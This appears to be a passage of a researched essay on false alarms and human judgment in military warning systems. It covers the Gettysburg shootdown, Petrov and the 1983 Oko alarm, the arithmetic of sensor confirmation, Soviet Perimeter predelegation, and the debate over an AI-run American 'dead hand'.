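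The Gettysburg had played no part in planning that day's air strikes on Yemen, and its crew wrongly believed that all the American aircraft had already landed. The ship's system labelled two Super Hornets coming in to land "unknown", and the crew then took one of them for an anti-ship missile.

At 23:25 GMT on 21 December the ship fired at the first jet. The jet's crew watched the missile launch and turn towards them, and ejected just before it hit. A minute later the ship fired at the second jet. Its pilot lit his afterburners and told his weapons officer to wait one more second before ejecting, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them. Someone radioed "Stop shooting at us." Seck reports that the officer who could have ordered the ship to cease fire did not do so until almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. The ship's crew also targeted a third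 Super Hornet but did not fire.

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames too little joint training, poor cohesion across the group and a "lack of forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that nobody challenged the captain's view of the situation firmly enough. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group. On the Vincennes, the officer who called out "possible commercial aircraft" got a raised hand in response, and nobody pursued the matter.

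The Navy judged the two captains by different standards. In 1988 Fogarty asked whether Rogers had acted reasonably on what he had been told, and found that he had. The Gettysburg investigators measured the decision against "the totality of information available" to the captain and found it "neither responsible nor prudent". Rogers's decision would probably have failed that test too, since the correct altitude was on a console a few feet away. The newer standard makes a captain answerable for all the information on his ship, which gives him a reason to build a crew that will report it to him. But the standard is very hard to meet in the few minutes of an engagement.

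The Navy relieved the Gettysburg's captain about a month after the shootdown. A senior officer told reporters that the Navy had also found the IFF fault across the fleet, and that more than 30 American warships had taken part in the fighting in the region. By December 2025 the Navy had spent over $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

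## Checking the alarm: the Soviet Oko satellites in 1983

On 26 September 1983, a computer in a bunker south of Moscow reported American missiles that did not exist, and the officer on duty didn't believe it. On the Vincennes, by contrast, the computer had the airliner's altitude right and people reported it wrongly. The false report in 1983 came from Oko ("eye"), the Soviet network of warning satellites. Soviet radars could detect warheads only after they had risen above the horizon, which might leave the leadership 15 minutes to act. Satellites that detected the launch might extend that to 30 minutes, according to *False alarm, nuclear danger* by the physicists Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000).

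### How Oko picked out a missile

A rocket's exhaust shines brightly in the infrared, but so does sunlight reflected from clouds and snow. American warning satellites looked straight down, and to tell a moving missile from a nearly stationary bright cloud, their processors compared each patch of ground with the same patch ten seconds earlier and later.

Oko's designers avoided most of the problem by having the satellites view the American missile fields from the side. Each satellite flew an elongated orbit that took it high over northern Europe, where it saw the fields at the edge of the Earth's disc. A missile that had climbed a few miles then stood out against black space. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, calculates that this worked only while the satellite was less than about 12 degrees above the horizon as seen from the missile. Each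 satellite was therefore useful for about six hours a day, so continuous cover took at least four satellites. The designers planned for nine, partly so that sunlight would be unlikely to blind every satellite on watch at once.

The sideways view also weakened reflected sunlight, which had to pass through a lot of air to reach the satellite. Forden and his co-authors believe the detectors used narrow infrared bands that missile exhaust emits strongly and the lower atmosphere absorbs. The same air hid the missile until it had climbed at least 10 kilometres, so the designers gave up roughly the first minute of warning to reduce false alarms.

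The network was unreliable. Of the first 13 satellites, launched between 1972 and 1979, only seven worked for more than 100 days, and the software also had problems. The Soviet military nevertheless put Oko on combat duty in 1982.

### Sun, cloud and satellite

On the night of the alarm, the satellite Cosmos 1382 was near the top of its orbit. Forden and colleagues worked out that, seen from the satellite, the sun was directly beyond Malmstrom Air Force Base, a Minuteman missile field in Montana. Clouds normally scatter sunlight in every direction, so little of it reaches any one satellite. At this angle, close to the autumn equinox, high clouds could have reflected a much stronger beam straight at the sensor, with little air above them to absorb the light. The computer then counted more launches as other clouds began to reflect sunlight.

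Anyone with the orbital data can calculate the positions of the sun and the satellite, so that part of the reconstruction is firm. The clouds are a guess, since the three physicists cite no weather record. They write "if there were indeed high clouds" and call their account speculation.

Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty, said that a six-month investigation attributed the false alarm to sunlight reflected from clouds, according to TIME's *Stanislav Petrov, Russian Who Averted Nuclear War* (2017). Podvig's history attributes it to software that could not handle the sun's reflections. The two explanations are compatible, because the sensor recorded real light and the program misclassified it.

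In 1984 the Soviet Union began watching the same missile fields from a second angle, with a satellite in geostationary orbit (one that stays above the same point on the Earth). The physicists thought this was consistent with their account, but Podvig's history shows that Moscow had registered that orbital position in 1981, so the plan was older than the alarm. Chatham House, a London policy institute, says in a case study of the incident that Petrov checked other Oko satellites and found matching readings. A mirror reflection should reach only one satellite at a time, so either that detail is wrong or the software had a fault that the reflection alone does not explain.

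### What Petrov knew and what he guessed

Petrov was a lieutenant colonel and a software engineer. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), he spent most of his time tuning Oko's programs and worked regular shifts at its control centre to stay familiar with the system.

Petrov described the night in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013). A siren went off and a red screen showed the word "launch", with the alert's reliability rated "highest". A minute later the siren sounded for a second missile, and then for a third, a fourth and a fifth. The screen changed to "missile strike". He telephoned the duty officer at army headquarters and reported a malfunction. He knew he was right only after 23 minutes had passed without an explosion.

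The same article says that Petrov decided not to report the launches to his superiors. That is misleading if, as most specialists think, the computer had already sent the alarm up the chain of command automatically. In that case, Petrov's contribution was his judgement that the alarm was false. *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, a note printed with Forden, Podvig and Postol (2001), draws on his interview with the Washington Post and says that he reached this judgement in less than five minutes.

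Petrov had three reasons to doubt the alarm. The system was new and he had seen its flaws himself, it was reporting only five missiles, and a separate group of observers had told him that they saw none. Chatham House adds that poor weather prevented any visual check, so the observers' report may have meant little.

Petrov didn't know what had caused the alarm, and his judgment that it was false was partly guesswork. His superiors had taught him that an American attack would be massive, and he reasoned that nobody starts a war with five missiles. That was sensible, but a real attack might have begun with a few missiles to blind radars or kill leaders. He was also suspicious because the alert had passed all of its "28 or 29" internal checks, which seemed too good to be true.

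Empty radar screens were a poor reason for a decision taken within five minutes, though many accounts mention them. RFE/RL, for example, says that the ground radars had failed to corroborate the launches "even minutes later". An American land-based missile took 25 to 30 minutes to arrive, and the radars could detect it for only about the last 15. For the first ten minutes or so, the screens would have been empty whether or not missiles were coming. In the terms used for the Patriot reports, R was 1, and the odds should not have moved. Empty screens became good evidence only later, while Petrov was waiting to learn whether he was right.

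Petrov reported a false alarm even though he put the chance of a real attack at 50-50. He told TIME that he "didn't want to be the one responsible for starting a third world war". At even odds, he gave more weight to the harm each mistake could do than to the probability.

### Could a program have done the same?

Some of Petrov's reasoning would have been easy to program. One rule could have marked any alarm of fewer than, say, 50 missiles as doubtful, which would have suited Soviet planning because the warning system's main purpose was to detect a massive attack. Another rule could have calculated the sun's position and discounted signals from places where a reflection was possible. Engineers later changed Oko's hardware and software to filter out such reflections.

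But they did this after September 1983. Oko's designers had known that reflected sunlight was a danger and had chosen the system's geometry to reduce it, but they still missed this case. Chatham House argues that programmers can include factors such as the number of missiles but cannot foresee every situation. Petrov knew enough about American strategy and the software to doubt the alarm without being able to explain it.

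Petrov's advantage was narrower than it looks. Forden points out in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that if the clouds had produced hundreds of apparent launches instead of five, Petrov's main reason for doubting the alarm would have disappeared, and the Soviet Union might have launched by mistake. A program with the 50-missile rule would have failed in the same situation.

The check also depended on who was on shift. Petrov was covering for a sick colleague that night. He had a civilian education, and he believed that the other officers, who had been through military schools, would have passed the alarm on as real. Nobody can test his belief, but it is an argument for employing people like Petrov and for putting good checks into software, which works the same way whoever is on duty.

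### Would there have been a war?

Popular accounts often say that Petrov saved the world, and the BBC article calls Soviet retaliation "almost certain" had he confirmed the strike. Pavel Podvig, one of the three physicists who reconstructed the alarm, makes the main case against this in *Did Stanislav Petrov save the world in 1983* (2022), a post on his blog, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces. He praises Petrov's decision but doubts that it averted a war.

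Above Petrov were the command centres of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff. Only the General Staff, with the political leaders, could have ordered action. Podvig says that on a warning they would at most have issued a preliminary command, which prepared the forces to retaliate but launched nothing. They would have launched only after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Soviet planners expected to absorb an attack and answer with whatever survived it. Perimeter, the subject of the next section, follows the same thinking, since leaders who can count on retaliating after a strike have less need to launch on a warning.

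Podvig infers much of this from what the Soviet Union built. In *Russian Early-Warning System and Danger of Inadvertent Launch* (2003), he points out that the satellites could not detect missiles fired from submarines and that the radar network had gaps. A country planning to launch on warning would have needed to close these gaps.

Bruce Blair, whose account of Perimeter appeared earlier, was less reassured. He thought Soviet leaders with a couple of minutes to decide would have retaliated if their officers had told them an attack was under way. Most Western observers at the time also believed the Soviet Union was prepared to launch on warning. Chatham House agrees with Podvig on the official posture, but in 2000 Podvig and his co-authors had described the launch arrangements of 1983 as unclear.

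On the available evidence, Podvig is probably right that a confirmed alarm would not by itself have launched missiles. But frightened leaders might not have followed doctrine, and the Soviet leaders were frightened at the time. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, and Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, had been worried about an American surprise attack since at least 1981.

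Podvig is less convincing when he says that somebody higher up would certainly have recognized the alarm as false. The higher command centres would have had the same satellite signal and, if Petrov had confirmed the alarm, his judgment that it was real. Radars would have provided the first evidence from a different kind of sensor, perhaps ten minutes or more after the first alert. Even then, empty radar screens would have ruled out a massive attack more firmly than an attack by five missiles, because Podvig himself says that the warning system could not deal with small attacks. Petrov may well have spared the Soviet command a dangerous quarter of an hour and perhaps a preliminary command, but the evidence that he prevented a war is thin.

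### Three other alarms

| Date | What appeared | Cause | What counted against it | How far the response went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | A massive Soviet strike, on American command-centre displays | A training tape in the working warning computer | Raw data from satellites and radars | Missile crews received a preliminary warning; at least ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off |
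| 3 June 1980 | 2 missiles, then 200, then 2,020 | A faulty chip in American communications equipment | Sensors with no launches; numbers that made no sense | Bomber crews started their engines; a command aircraft took off in the Pacific |
| 26 September 1983 | Five American missiles | Sunlight, probably reflected by high clouds | Petrov's doubts, then the absence of explosions | No known change in Soviet forces |
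| 25 January 1995 | One rocket climbing off Norway | A scientific rocket that resembled a submarine missile | Satellites with no launches from American missile fields | President Yeltsin activated his nuclear briefcase |

The 1979 alarm was the most convincing of the four because the tape simulated a full Soviet attack. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, notes that it appeared at four command centres, so it did not look like a local fault. But all four displays were showing the same error. Officers ended the alarm within minutes by checking the satellites and radars, which the tape had not affected.

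In 1980 US officers had similar evidence and made worse use of it. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs the timeline from declassified documents that disagree in places. NORAD, the North American air defence command, constantly sent other command centres a message giving the number of incoming missiles, partly to check that the circuits worked. A 47-cent chip began inserting the digit 2 into the count at random. At 2:25 a.m. on 3 June, a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed 200 missiles. Two minutes later its duty officer sent the crews to their aircraft. A minute after that, NORAD reported that no sensor had detected a launch.

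The Pentagon's display then began to show missiles too. At one point it listed 220 as having already landed. By then every command post was convinced the data were wrong, but at 2:49 an officer called a higher-level conference, which led to the launch of the command aircraft in the Pacific. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false reading. Three days later the fault recurred while NORAD was trying to reproduce it, and Strategic Air Command sent its crews to the bombers again.

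Podvig concludes that a human in the loop guarantees little. The officers had access to sensor data that showed no attack, but their procedures gave great weight to the display and gave them no way to say that they didn't trust it. He notes that sending crews to their aircraft was a reversible step, which is the best defence of the first order, though not of the second. TIME quotes a 1980 memo in which Harold Brown, the defence secretary, warned President Carter to expect more misleading indications but saw "no chance" that ambiguous computer data would lead to irretrievable action.

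According to the National Security Archive (2019), William Odom, an official on the White House security staff, argued in 1979 against an American plan to launch missiles rapidly on electronic warning because he thought the warning systems were "just not good enough".

The 1995 alarm came from radars that had detected a real rocket, whereas the 1983 alarm was a satellite error that only radars could check. The rocket was larger than those usually fired from the Norwegian site. By coincidence, its stages separated at speeds and heights like those of an American Trident missile, and its path crossed the route from the American missile fields to Moscow. A warhead exploding there could have blinded Russian radars before a larger attack. Satellites helped check the alarm by showing no launches from those fields, but they could not rule out a submarine attack because Oko was unable to detect launches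 from submarines.

### The arithmetic of confirmation

Requiring two sensors to agree before anybody acts can make false alarms extremely rare. If the sensors fail independently, the number of false alarms they produce together is roughly

double alarms per year = r₁ × r₂ × (d₁ + d₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the false alarms that each sensor produces in a year and d₁ and d₂ are how long each alarm lasts, as a fraction of a year. Suppose that satellites and radars each produce two false alarms a year and each alarm lasts 20 minutes. There are 525,600 minutes in a year, so the result is 2 × 2 × 40 ÷ 525,600, or about 0.0003 a year. That is one double alarm in about 3,300 years.

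Now suppose that 1 percent of false alarms have a cause that affects both sensors. At two false alarms a year, that means one double alarm every 50 years. This rare shared cause removes nearly all of the gain, and better sensors would not restore it unless the shared cause also became rarer. If both signals pass through one faulty computer, the second sensor may add no protection.

Whether one signal can check another depends on where the two come together. In 1979 the training tape affected the command-centre displays but not the raw data from the satellites and radars. After the second 1980 alarm, NORAD switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software, which was a better remedy than a second copy of the same machine. Matching readings from other Oko satellites would have deserved little weight in 1983 because the satellites shared a design and a program, as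 the two Patriot batteries did in 2003.

People can also be the shared cause of errors, as they may have been on the Vincennes. An officer who has just heard a satellite alarm may read an ambiguous radar echo as a missile, and in a tense month the whole chain of command may be expecting an attack.

Requiring a second sensor to confirm an alarm takes time and can cause real attacks to be missed. If each sensor independently detects 95 percent of attacks, a rule that needs both will catch about 90 percent. Waiting for radar would also have used up the extra 15 minutes of warning that Oko was meant to give the Soviet leadership. Leaders who can retaliate after an attack can wait that long, but a Patriot crew with 25 seconds cannot.

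### Why surviving the alarms proves little

It is tempting to say that four serious alarms and no war show that the safeguards work. Suppose that each alarm had the same chance p of leading to war. The chance of surviving all four is

(1 − p)⁴

The world would have survived all four 66 percent of the time if p were 10 percent, and 6 percent of the time if p were 50 percent. Four survivals therefore make a 50 percent risk unlikely, but they do little to distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 0.1 percent risk.

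Counting every minor alert adds little evidence about how well the safeguards work. In 1979 and 1980 the Americans held 1,500 to 2,000 missile display conferences a year, their lowest level of alert, and none led to war. Almost all of them concerned launches or other events that nobody took for an attack, so they barely tested the safeguards.

The record is also incomplete. Before June 1980 NORAD did not record false reports from its own computers and communications equipment, which it estimated at two or three a year. The Soviet Union kept Petrov's alarm secret, and Podvig believes that it also had a training-tape accident in the 1970s. Each unknown alarm is another that did not lead to war, but together they mean that dangerous moments came more often than the list suggests.

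The list also has a deeper bias. If one of these alarms had led to a full nuclear war, there might be few or no historians left to record it. People who can study the record will nearly always find that every alarm ended safely, whether the risk was small or large. The bias is not complete, since a war in 1983 would probably have left survivors, some of whom would have known how it began. But it makes an unbroken run of good outcomes weaker evidence of safety than an unbroken run of safe airline landings.

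The details of each alarm are more informative than its safe outcome because they show which safeguard worked and whether it would work again. After the 1979 alarm, the Pentagon built a separate training facility so that nobody could load a training tape into the working system. Seven months after that alarm, the failed chip caused another. Each repair fixed the last fault, but Forden argues that complex organizations running complex machines will keep running into new ones.

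Safeguards can also decay. Russia had a full set of warning satellites in 1995, but only four remained in 2001, when a fire at the control centre cut contact with them. A replacement system followed, but a December 2025 headline in Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Early warning* described the satellite part of the network as "not in good shape". In 2003 Podvig thought such losses unlikely to raise the danger much, because the Russian military had never relied on the system. If he is wrong, a Russian president would now have less reason to wait after detecting a rocket like the Norwegian one.

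## Authority granted in advance: the Soviet Perimeter system

Soviet engineers built Perimeter to order retaliation if the country's leaders were killed, but its defenders value it mainly because it gave those leaders a reason to wait. If satellites reported an attack and the leaders doubted the report, as Petrov did in 1983, they could switch Perimeter on instead of launching. If the alarm was false, nothing more would happen, but if a real attack killed them, the order to retaliate would still reach the surviving missiles.

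Strategists call this predelegation, meaning that before a crisis, leaders give others the authority to act if stated conditions are met. A captain who sets Aegis to fire at anything above a certain speed also grants authority in advance, but he is still there to stop it from firing.

Nearly everything public about Perimeter comes from a few people. Valery Yarynich, a colonel who worked on it, gave Bruce Blair key details in the early 1990s, according to West Hawaii Today. He also talked to two journalists who published accounts in 2009, Nicholas Thompson in Wired and David Hoffman in his book *The Dead Hand*. Hoffman's book draws largely on the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a Communist Party official who dealt with arms decisions, according to the Wilson Center's *Book Discussion*. Kataev also took part in the interviews collected in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, a study for the Pentagon by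 Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995). When these accounts agree, they may be relying on the same one or two people.

### The chain of conditions

Thompson and Hoffman describe a sequence in which each step opens the way to the next:

1. In a crisis, the military leadership switches the system on.
2. Sensors detect nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.
3. The system tries to reach the leadership and fails.
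4. Officers in a bunker decide whether to launch the command rockets.
5. The rockets fly over the missile fields and broadcast the launch order.

Each step can go wrong.

By Blair's account, the General Staff, the highest military body, switches Perimeter on by sending a "fail deadly" message to a special radio station near Moscow. The message contains part of the unlock codes that normally stop lower units from launching without permission, and it lets the station act independently. When an interviewer asked in December 1992 whether an earthquake could trigger the system, Varfolomei Korobushin, a general who had been responsible for the missile forces' control systems, said that it was off and that the military would activate it only during a crisis.

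How long Perimeter might stay on then depends on what counts as a crisis. In the same conversation, Kataev said that his department considered the early 1980s "a pre-wartime period" and kept someone on duty every night. By that standard, the leadership could have had grounds to leave Perimeter on for years.

Accounts of Perimeter variously list sensors for light, ground shock, radiation and air pressure to detect nuclear explosions. An earthquake shakes the ground but produces no nuclear flash or burst of radiation, so it would satisfy a rule that accepts any one signal but not a rule that requires several together. Korobushin spoke of a "combination", while *Dead Hand Revealed* (Rijmenants 2010) joins the signals with "or" when summarizing an interview with Kataev.

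Suppose three kinds of sensor each give one false reading a year, at random, and each reading lasts an hour. A rule that accepts any one of them would produce three false detections a year, while a rule that requires all three at once would produce about one every 25 million years, provided that the errors are unrelated.

Even perfect sensors could show only that a bomb had exploded, not who was responsible. A Soviet warhead that detonated in an accident, or a missile from China, would produce the same flash and shock as an American one, so either could be mistaken for an American attack. Slate asked whether an accidental or terrorist explosion in Russia could trigger Perimeter.

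Thompson told KPBS (2009) that the system shuts itself off if it can still communicate with the defence ministries, because it counts contact as proof that people are alive. Silence is weaker evidence that they are dead, just as the lack of a transponder reply was weak evidence that the Tornado was hostile. After the Cold War, Russia's central command system periodically dropped into a neutral state in which it could not send orders, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and Blair (1997) wrote that the country's warning and command systems were deteriorating. Being deep underground can also block communication. In 1983 Yarynich spent ten days in a flooded tunnel in the Urals testing whether a radio signal could get out of the mountain.

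An explosion can also cut the lines that the system uses to check on the leadership. Suppose, using invented figures, that while Perimeter is on, the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion is 1 in 10,000, that communications are down for unrelated reasons 1 hour in 1,000, and that the officers launch half the time. If the explosion doesn't affect communications, the chance of a mistaken retaliation is 1 in 20 million. If the explosion itself cuts contact half the time, the chance is 1 in 40,000, or 500 times higher. A single accident near Moscow could plausibly cause both the explosion and the loss of contact.

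**The officers.** *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, an essay by Beudot based largely on Hoffman's book, puts three duty officers in the bunker, while the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes a single man with a launch button. Yarynich called the crew the "last layer of sanity" and thought they might refuse to fire because half the world would already be in ruins. Hoffman suspected that well-drilled officers would press the button.

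Soviet exercises offer some evidence for Yarynich's view. Many officers who received a launch order called headquarters to confirm it, and when forces once went on high alert by accident, all but one officer did nothing or telephoned. But the Perimeter crew would be deciding because headquarters was not answering. They would also lack Petrov's advantages, and might know little beyond the system's report that its conditions had been met.

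They would have more time than he had, because they would not have to give their order before an incoming warhead struck. They could spend hours trying to restore contact, unless they feared that another wave of attacks would destroy the remaining missiles.

The command rockets would take about 30 minutes to cross the missile fields, sending firing signals directly to the missiles, including those on trucks. Blair says that local crews would take no part. This spared the military the delay of officers phoning headquarters, but it also removed the last people who could refuse. The unlock codes would also do little to prevent a launch, because the General Staff would have released its part of them when it switched the system on.

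### The test of November 1984

On 13 November 1984 the Soviet military tested the broadcast. It launched a missile from the Kapustin Yar test site, and about 40 minutes later an SS-18, one of the largest Soviet missiles, launched from its silo in Kazakhstan. *The Dead Hand* (Smith, 2009) recounts that Western satellites observed the test but no one considered it important.

According to Blair, the General Staff had started the exercise from a simulated war room in Leningrad. The radio station near Moscow then passed the launch order to the first missile, a communications rocket, which relayed it from space to the SS-18. The SS-18 flew towards the Kamchatka peninsula in the far east.

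The test showed that a rocket could launch a distant missile by radio. It revealed much less about the earlier steps, because it took place without a nuclear attack on Soviet soil or the loss of the General Staff. At most, the engineers could have fed simulated signals into the detectors.

### Was the launch ever automatic?

The plainest claim that Perimeter was fully automatic comes from Korobushin's 1992 interview. He said the Soviet military had a system "in place" that would launch all its remaining missiles even if an attack had destroyed every command centre and killed every leader. He said the sensors would fire the command rockets without anyone pushing a button.

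Nine months later Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, told the same interviewer that he and his subordinates had designed that trigger. The director of his institute and the party secretary in charge of military industry approved it, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, chief of the General Staff, rejected it on the advice of Korobushin, a general he trusted. The trigger "was never realized", Surikov said in the interview, which Hines and colleagues recorded.

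| Witness or author | Connection to the system | What launches the command rockets |
|---|---|---|
| Korobushin, 1992 | Ran control systems for the missile forces | Sensors alone, once the system is on |
| Surikov, 1993 | Designed the automatic trigger | Not the sensors; the military rejected that design |
| Blair, 1993 | Interviewed designers, operators and US officials | Equipment, with a small team performing "mechanical procedures" |
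| Kataev, as Rijmenants summarizes him | Senior party official for defence | Central command, or sensors alone after leaders remove a block |
| Yarynich, through Hoffman and Thompson | Worked on Perimeter | Officers in the bunker |

Hoffman sides with Surikov. He said in ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* (2009) that the Soviet leadership considered a fully automatic system, called Dead Hand, and rejected it in favour of Perimeter with its "human firewall" of officers. Many other people use the two names interchangeably, which may explain some of the confusion.

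Surikov is probably right. An engineer has little reason to claim falsely that his own design was rejected, and Yarynich, who had worked on Perimeter, also described officers making the choice. Korobushin was telling an American that a 1980 US directive on nuclear targeting "would have been futile", which gave him a reason to make the Soviet system sound formidable. But Korobushin had held the more relevant job, and both interviews survive only as summaries written from notes, so the question remains open.

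Blair's "mechanical procedures" and Hoffman's "firewall" may describe the same people. If the rockets cannot fly until the officers act, the officers are in the loop, however the manual describes their task. But that protects people only if the officers would ever refuse to act.

### The argument that Perimeter bought time

Thompson told KPBS that the Soviets built the system to deter themselves from launching on a false warning, and that "overall, it made us safer". Blair and Hoffman also thought that it relieved the pressure on Soviet leaders. Their argument has five premises:

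1. A leader who receives a doubtful warning is under pressure to launch, because if he waits he may die before he can give the order.
2. If he dies, Perimeter will get the order through.
3. He knows this and trusts the system.
4. He can therefore switch it on and wait.
5. Waiting exposes a false alarm, because no explosions follow.

Soviet leaders would have had little time to decide whether to launch, though exactly how little is uncertain. Korobushin said that Soviet commanders did not consider an attack confirmed until radar had plotted the missiles' path, about 14 minutes before the first impact. An order took 13 seconds to reach the launch sites, and missiles needed 60 seconds to get ready, which left the leaders almost 13 minutes. They were not always in a good position to use that time. In a 1972 exercise, Leonid Brezhnev "trembled" when asked to push a launch button and wanted to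 know whether it was definitely an exercise, according to the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009). Konstantin Chernenko, who led the country during the 1984 test, spent much of his time in power in hospital.

The Pershing II, an American missile that reached Western Europe in 1983, frightened Soviet planners more. They feared it could hit Moscow in about six minutes, before they could confirm an attack. Kataev noted that it could not reach most of the Soviet Union's own missiles. Perimeter suited this threat well, because such a strike would kill the leaders but leave much of the arsenal intact.

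Perimeter did much less about an attack on the arsenal itself. Surikov said that knowledgeable Soviet leaders did not believe their communications, launchers and missiles could absorb a full American strike and respond effectively, so they leaned towards striking first. His account weakens the premise that Perimeter could assure retaliation, because preserving the launch order offers little reassurance to a leader who expects to have few missiles left to receive it.

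Podvig's view creates the opposite difficulty. If the Soviet Union already planned to absorb an attack and retaliate with what survived, its leaders needed less persuading to wait. The argument works best for a leader who expects many missiles to survive but would launch on warning because he fears that he himself would be killed. Some Soviet leaders may have thought this way, but none of these accounts describes one who switched Perimeter on and waited out an alarm. Perimeter was on duty in 1995, when Yeltsin followed the Norwegian rocket on his briefcase terminal, but there is no evidence here that it influenced him.

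The strongest of the five claims is that waiting exposes a false alarm. Waiting showed Petrov's alarm to be false after 23 minutes, but a leader who waits out a real attack loses the chance to launch before the missiles land.

Even if all five premises hold, the system may not have made the world safer. It reduces the risk that a frightened leader launches by mistake, but it adds the risk that the chain of conditions is completed by mistake. The added risk should be close to zero while the system is off, so the rules for switching it on and off matter as much as the sensors.

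### A secret deterrent

Soviet officials kept Perimeter secret from the country it was supposed to deter. Yarynich later told Hoffman that this was "utter stupidity", because a retaliatory system deters an enemy only if the enemy knows about it. In Stanley Kubrick's 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, the title character makes the same complaint about a Soviet doomsday machine.

The secrecy is consistent with the argument about gaining time, which requires only that Soviet leaders knew about the system. According to Thompson, there was also a practical reason for secrecy, since the Americans might have found a way to disable or trick Perimeter. But an American planner who believed that killing a few hundred people in Moscow would paralyse the Soviet arsenal had a reason to consider doing so, and knowing about Perimeter would have removed that reason. George Shultz, who was secretary of state when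 the system entered service, was never told about it.

### Switching it off

The General Staff can turn Perimeter on with one message, but turning it off requires someone who is alive, still in contact and willing to admit that the crisis is over. That willingness may be the hardest condition to meet in a long confrontation like that of the early 1980s, when there was a reason every month to leave the system on for another.

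The problem is worse in war. If a few nuclear weapons exploded, contact with Moscow broke, and the surviving politicians on both sides agreed to stop, the officers in the bunker might not hear of it. They would have authority to retaliate, but none to negotiate and no way to learn that the other side wanted to. Korobushin said that Soviet plans called for full force in reply to any nuclear use, however limited, so a small exchange could have become a general one after both governments had decided against it.

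Defenders of Perimeter can reply that an order from living leaders would have similar effects, and that a crew whose action is needed for a launch can at least wait. That is true of the version with officers, but the automatic version would have launched as soon as its conditions were met, which is a good reason to believe that Akhromeev rejected it.

### American commanders with authority in advance

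The United States faced the same problem and relied more on people. Blair wrote that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, American commanders had authority to order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with the national leadership and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. These conditions are almost the same as Perimeter's. In 1993, Blair presumed that the arrangement was still in force.

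The Americans also kept a command aircraft in the air around the clock for much of the Cold War so that they could still respond after an attack on Washington. Thompson compared its effect to Perimeter's, with the difference that the Americans told the Soviets about the aircraft.

A commander in an aircraft can listen to radio traffic, ask questions and notice that something doesn't fit, but he can also panic, be wrong or act without authority. Blair pointed out that the American and Russian militaries both held all the codes needed for an all-out attack, contrary to the popular belief that only a president could supply them.

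The Institute for Security and Technology's *NC3 Primer on Strategic Warning Decision Support and Adaptive Targeting Subsystems* (2025) describes the president's authority to use nuclear weapons as exclusive. A president with exclusive authority could still have decided in advance that certain commanders may act if he is dead, so the public cannot tell from the formal rule whether any predelegation continues. The institute's 2026 primer, *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, says deterrence rests on a credible guarantee that American forces can strike "under any circumstances". Perimeter was meant to provide the same guarantee for Soviet forces.

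### Proposals for an American dead hand

In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, published in August 2019, the American deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin argued that the United States might need an automated system of its own because presidents have less and less time to respond to an attack. Soviet bombers took hours to arrive, land-based missiles about 30 minutes and submarine-launched missiles about 15. A hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at five times the speed of sound or more, might arrive six minutes after launch.

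Under their proposal, the president would decide beforehand how to respond to various kinds of attack. An AI system would then detect an attack, choose among the approved responses and direct the forces. They describe this as more than a "dead man" switch, because the system would assess the incoming threat for itself.

Perimeter waits for explosions and for the leaders' silence, while the proposed system would act on warning, before either. It would therefore lack the evidence that led Perimeter's defenders to consider Perimeter safer, and a false alarm like Petrov's could lead straight to a launch. The president would gain time to think about policy in the months before a crisis but lose the chance to question a particular warning.

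Lowther and McGiffin are more cautious than their title suggests. They acknowledge that AI has failed many times and that a system can't learn nuclear war by playing it repeatedly, as it can with Go. They also offer three alternatives: forces that can survive a first strike and retaliate later, a policy of striking first on strategic warning, and missiles deployed close enough to put an adversary under the same time pressure. They say their main concern is the shrinking decision time, not which option the country picks. The first alternative, with mobile missiles that are hard to find, is closest to the reasoning behind Perimeter because it lets the president wait.

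Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, noted the proposal's "eerie similarities" to the Soviet system. O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, made the fullest reply, and began by disputing the claim that warning time is disappearing. Russia's Avangard glide vehicle manoeuvres in flight, but over a long distance it is slower than an ordinary ballistic missile, so a president would have more time. Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, could hit a harbour but not a command centre in Nebraska. Submarines could already fire cruise missiles at Washington during the Cold War, and the United States prepared by dispersing its leaders.

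That last point is a concession that a surprise attack on Washington could succeed. O'Brien answers that there are simpler ways to survive one, such as mobile command posts, refuelling the president's aircraft in flight, or sealed instructions in submarines. Britain already uses sealed instructions, called letters of last resort, in which each prime minister tells submarine commanders what to do if the government has been destroyed. The letters are the simplest form of predelegation, and a human officer has to establish that the conditions hold.

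He also argues that an adversary would try to flood American sensors with false signals before a conflict, and that the fighting would destroy many of the satellites and networks that supplied the rest of the data. A Go program always has the exact position on the board, but a system commanding nuclear forces might be unable to determine whether its data were real. Officers would have the same difficulty, as O'Brien admits. But they can decide that they don't know, while a system that must act within six minutes needs a rule for whether to launch when the data are doubtful, and either choice could be disastrous.

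O'Brien does want AI to help with warning. In 1962 American analysts had photographs of a Soviet ship loading at a nuclear storage base and later unloading in Cuba, but they did not connect them until January 1963, after the crisis ended. A program that connected such evidence quickly would have given President Kennedy better information without making any decision for him.

### Dead Hand as a threat, 2025

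Perimeter outlived the Soviet Union. In 2009 Blair thought it was in much the same condition as before, while Hoffman saw signs that the Russians had begun shutting down parts of it. Lowther and McGiffin cite a later interview in which Viktor Yesin, a former senior officer of the missile forces, said it had been improved and was working.

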